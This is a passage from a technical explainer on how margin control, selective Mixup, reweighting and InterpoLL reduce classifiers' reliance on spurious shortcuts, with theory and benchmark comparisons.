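This happens because ordinary training gradually approaches the max-margin solution. The shortcut is ten times as large as the true signal, so a weight of only 0.1 gives a margin of 1 to the 900 or so examples where the shortcut is right. The model can then fit the remaining hundred, which are the exceptions, by memorising their noise. Weights that copy one exception's noise raise that example's margin by about 298 units and typically change any other example's margin by only about 17. The memorised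 noise doesn't help with new exceptions, and the model got only about 30% of those right.

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the true signal if the number of noise coordinates exceeds a constant times k·log(3n), where k is the number of exceptions and n is the number of training examples. In the experiment, k·log(3n) is about 800, and the inequalities in the proof imply a constant in the thousands, but there are only 300 coordinates. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment, although the experiment's result is consistent with the theorem's conclusion.

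Weight decay, which worked best in Chidambaram and Ge's tests, did not help much here. In a version with 800 coordinates, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. The shortcut needs less weight than the true signal, so penalising weights favours the shortcut.

### Losses that even out the margins

Puli and colleagues call their remedy margin control. It covers any loss that falls until the margin reaches a threshold and rises after that. One of their four versions, σ-stitch, follows the ordinary loss up to a threshold u and then mirrors it:

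- log(1 + exp(−m)) if the margin m is at most u
- log(1 + exp(m − 2u)) if m is larger than u

With u = 3, the loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.31 at margins of 1 and 5. Another version, spectral decoupling, adds the squared-logit penalty that Beck and colleagues used.

On the artificial data, the linear models trained with margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes. This is because, by Theorem 2, when there are more training examples than coordinates, only one linear model gives every example the same margin b, and it has a weight of b on the true signal and zero on everything else. A network with 200 hidden units also reached 100% with margin control, but stayed below 40% with ordinary training.

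Two-class label smoothing also fits this definition because its loss has a finite margin target. It is not one of the four losses in the paper, but Theorem 2 applies to it directly. With α = 0.1 and no weight decay, the best linear model for this data has a weight of 2.94 on the true signal and zero on the shortcut.

The benchmark results are less dramatic. Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments. Just Train Twice, one of the methods they compared, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table shows average worst-group accuracy over two runs. The first number in each cell comes from settings chosen with group labels in the validation data, and the second from settings chosen without them.

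| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |

All four margin-control losses beat ERM on all three datasets, with and without group labels, but evening out the margins may not be the only reason. The classes in these datasets are unbalanced, so the researchers used versions of their losses with separate settings for each class. ERM had no such adjustment, and a class-specific setting can help a rare class whether or not the margins within it are even. Adding the same adjustment to ERM would show how much of the gain comes from the margins.

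ERM's results also depended heavily on its settings. On CelebA, ERM exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while models trained with any of the margin-control losses exceeded 70% with all eight. The best ERM run used a large learning rate and strong weight decay, and had nearly equal losses on typical examples and exceptions. Puli and colleagues suggest that such settings have a similar effect to margin control because they keep the margins from growing.

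### The condition for help and harm

The two papers are compatible. In both, encouraging even margins favours the feature that predicts the label most consistently, while the ordinary loss or weight decay favours the feature that provides more margin per unit of weight. The papers differ in which of these features is spurious.

The ratio μ²/s quantifies this. In the training data of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut has μ = 8 and s = 36, so its ratio is about 1.8. The true signal has no within-class variance, so its ratio is infinite. In the earlier linear example with a faint background, the ratio was 300 for the background and 12 for the object.

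As in that example, each feature's contribution to a smoothed model's average margin is roughly proportional to its ratio if the noise is independent and there is no weight decay. If the spurious feature then changes sign at test time, the average margin becomes proportional to

(μ²/s of the intended feature) − (μ²/s of the spurious feature)

This is positive only if the intended feature has the higher ratio. A two-valued background that matches the class in more than about 98% of cases has a ratio above 12, so an object with a ratio of 12 does not meet this condition.

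Softening the labels makes a large difference only if ordinary training would have preferred the other feature:

| Data | Higher μ²/s | Favoured by ordinary training | Effect of softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small true signal, large shortcut with exceptions | True signal | Shortcut | Help |
| Variable object, faint fixed background | Background | Object | Harm |
| Variable object, strong fixed background | Background | Background | Little change, both fail |
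| Strong constant object, variable background | Object | Object | Little change, both succeed |

Weight decay protects a smoothed model from a faint fixed background, but it has the opposite effect in the data of Puli and colleagues. According to the earlier formula, μ²/(κs + β), the true signal contributes more than the shortcut only while β is below about 0.027. Above that, the shortcut contributes more because it is so much larger.

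The condition also depends on having more training examples than parameters. The benchmark networks of Puli and colleagues are trained on fewer examples than they have parameters, so uniform margins alone do not determine which features those networks use.

### Choosing which images to mix

Mixup offers another way to change the balance, because the choice of partners affects how well the background predicts the label. Yao and colleagues call their method LISA, for Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation. It uses two rules:

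- Same class, different background: LISA might blend a cow on grass with a cow on sand. The label stays 100% cow, so this rule softens the background but not the label.
- Same background, different class: LISA might blend a cow on grass with a horse on grass. The label is softened as in ordinary Mixup, but the grass looks the same at every mixing weight λ and no longer reveals it.

With two classes and two backgrounds, every pair under either rule contains one image where the background matches the class and one exception. The value of y·x for the background therefore averages zero across the pairs, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

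On Waterbirds and CelebA, Yao and colleagues chose between the two rules with equal probability. On CivilComments, which has eight demographic groups instead of two backgrounds, they used only the first. The table compares their method's worst-group accuracy with that of two simpler methods that give rare groups extra weight.

| Method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
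| ERM with extra weight for rare groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Mixup with extra weight for rare groups | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA was about 25 points better than plain ERM on Waterbirds, but only 1.2 points better than ERM with extra weight for the rare groups. Most of the gain on that dataset therefore did not require mixing. Yao and colleagues also proved, for Gaussian data and squared error, that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary Mixup when the spurious correlation is strong. The guarantee includes an error term that grows as the exceptions become rarer, so it does not cover data without exceptions.

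### How much of the gain comes from resampling

Choosing partners by group also changes how often training uses each image. Under the same-background rule, every landbird on land is paired with a waterbird on land, so the 56 training images of waterbirds on land make up about 37% of the images in the pairs. Training uses each of them about 32 times as often as it otherwise would.

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested whether resampling explains the improvement from selective mixup. They added a control that earlier studies had not included. They selected pairs by the same rules but put both images into the training batch unmixed, with their original labels, then dropped half of the images at random to keep the batch the same size. Any difference between this control and ERM must come from resampling.

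On Waterbirds, the best form of selective Mixup used the same-background rule. It did about as well as sampling all four combinations of bird and background equally. Teney and colleagues attribute the gain from selective Mixup here entirely to resampling. Most of their runs trained only a linear classifier on pretrained ResNet-50 features, but they report similar results after fine-tuning the whole network. On CivilComments, the same rule worked better without mixing.

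This result fits the variance argument. Balanced sampling already makes μ zero for the background, so softened labels should no longer favour it. Mixing the images and labels is then unlikely to do harm, but there is also little left to correct.

Mixing helped on some other data. On yearbook portraits from different periods, Mixup between images of the same class beat ERM, although pairing images this way does not by itself change how often each class appears. Combining it with balanced classes worked even better. But when Teney and colleagues swapped the ordinary and the shifted portraits, the methods that had helped became harmful. Resampling had helped because the original test data had more balanced classes than the training data, and the swap removed that advantage.

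Han and colleagues combine the two ideas in their reweighted Mixup. They mix random pairs but weight each image's part of the loss by that image's importance. If a rare image has ten times the weight of a common one from another class, and the two are blended equally, the loss is lowest when the model gives the rare image's class a probability of about 91%, rather than 50%. Reweighting therefore changes the softened label as well as the example's influence. When the groups are unknown, the method estimates the weights from how uncertain the model is about each image during training.

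### Using a biased model to find the exceptions

Group labels are often unavailable, but a model that relies on a shortcut can help identify the examples where the shortcut fails, because it tends to get them wrong. Two methods for language tasks use this idea in different ways. In MNLI, a large dataset for the standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, sentence pairs with many words in common usually have the label "entailment", and models learn to rely on the overlap.

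*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) describes confidence regularisation, which softens the training target mainly for examples that a biased model classifies correctly with high confidence. Training then pushes the main model less strongly towards high confidence on examples that the shortcut is enough to classify.

A simplified version of their formula shows how this differs from ordinary label smoothing. Suppose the true signal is always 1 in the direction of the class, and the shortcut is 1 on easy examples and −1 on exceptions. If α is 0.4 for easy examples and 0.1 for exceptions, the target margins are 1.39 and 2.94. A linear model reaches both with a weight of 2.17 on the true signal and −0.78 on the shortcut. The shortcut therefore counts as evidence against the class, whereas uniform smoothing would give it a weight of zero.

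Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, leave the labels alone and soften the shortcut. Their method, InterpoLL, works as follows:

1. Train a small language model in the ordinary way. The examples it gets wrong count as exceptions, and the rest as typical.
2. For each typical example in a batch, draw a random exception from the same class.
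3. Replace the typical example's internal representation with a blend of the two, in which the exception has a weight between 0 and 0.5.
4. Keep the original label, and leave the exceptions themselves unchanged.

Blending can change μ²/s substantially. Suppose a shortcut matches the class in 95% of cases, the small model finds all the exceptions, and blending acts on the shortcut linearly. The shortcut's value on typical examples is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of always being 1, and its μ²/s falls from 4.3 to about 1. Blending two examples of the same class also averages out some of the variation in the intended feature, which would raise a μ²/s of 12 to about 18. InterpoLL would therefore push even a model trained with softened labels towards the intended feature.

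Korakakis and colleagues compared these methods using BERT, with five runs each. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. The last column gives accuracy on the rare groups in CivilComments.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | CivilComments, average (%) | CivilComments, rare groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
| Mixup | 84.7 | 69.3 | 84.9 | 66.9 |
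| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 84.2 | 67.2 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 70.7 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 |

InterpoLL did best on both difficult tests and lost at most half a point on the ordinary ones. Because it blends every typical example with an exception, it also exposes the model to exceptions more often. The comparison does not separate the effect of this extra exposure from the effect of blending, as the unmixed control by Teney and colleagues would. But methods that give exceptions extra weight without blending, such as Just Train Twice, reached only about 72% on HANS, so extra exposure may not explain all of InterpoLL's gain.

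A model can rely less on a shortcut and still represent it. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily another model could extract the word overlap from the representations, on a scale where higher means easier. The score was 2.9 for ERM and 2.7 for InterpoLL, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Confidence regularisation scored 4.5, the highest of all the methods. The simplified example suggests this may be because a model has to represent a shortcut to count it as evidence against a class.

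Using errors to find exceptions has a weakness, because mislabelled examples also look like exceptions. Korakakis and colleagues report that InterpoLL performed much better than ERM when they changed 5% of the labels at random. However, ERM's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise. The result needs an independent check before it counts as evidence for InterpoLL.

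### When the background never varies

All the selective methods learn from exceptions, so they fail or change character if the background always matches the class:

| Method | What it needs | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin control | An intended feature with a higher μ²/s | Favours the fixed background if the object varies |
| LISA | Classes that share backgrounds | Has no pairs to mix |
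| Resampling and reweighted Mixup | Rare groups to emphasise | Cannot separate object from background |
| InterpoLL | Examples that a biased model gets wrong | Has no useful partners |
| Confidence regularisation | Examples that a biased model finds hard | Becomes nearly uniform label smoothing |

Even Theorem 2 needs at least one example where the shortcut doesn't match the label. If the shortcut in that data always matched the label, both it and the true signal would be constant, and many combinations of the two would give even margins. Gradient descent from zero would favour the shortcut, which would contribute about 100 times as much to the margin because it is ten times as large. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because every example is easy for a biased model if the background never varies. Confidence regularisation would then soften all the labels, which is the case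 where Chidambaram and Ge predict harm.

When the background is faint, two options require no exceptions. One is weight decay, as in the earlier examples. The other is adding random noise to every input during training, which has nearly the same effect. Noise with variance τ² changes a feature's ratio to μ²/(s + τ²), and in the linear approximation it is equivalent to a weight decay of κτ². In the earlier example with a background of 0.1 and an object averaging 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the background's ratio from 300 to about 1 but leaves the object's close to 12. The object then provides about 92% of the average margin. Neither option works if the background is as strong as the object.

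When the background is strong, someone has to create the missing exceptions, for example by pasting some of the animals onto the other class's background. This requires knowing that the background is spurious, but it may not take many images. By the calculation above, an object with a ratio of 12 starts to outweigh the background once about 2% of the photographs have the wrong background, or about 95 images in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. That share does not depend on how strong the background is, because μ²/s has no units. Softened labels could then have an advantage over ordinary ones, as in the data of Puli and colleagues, unless the network memorises the altered photographs.
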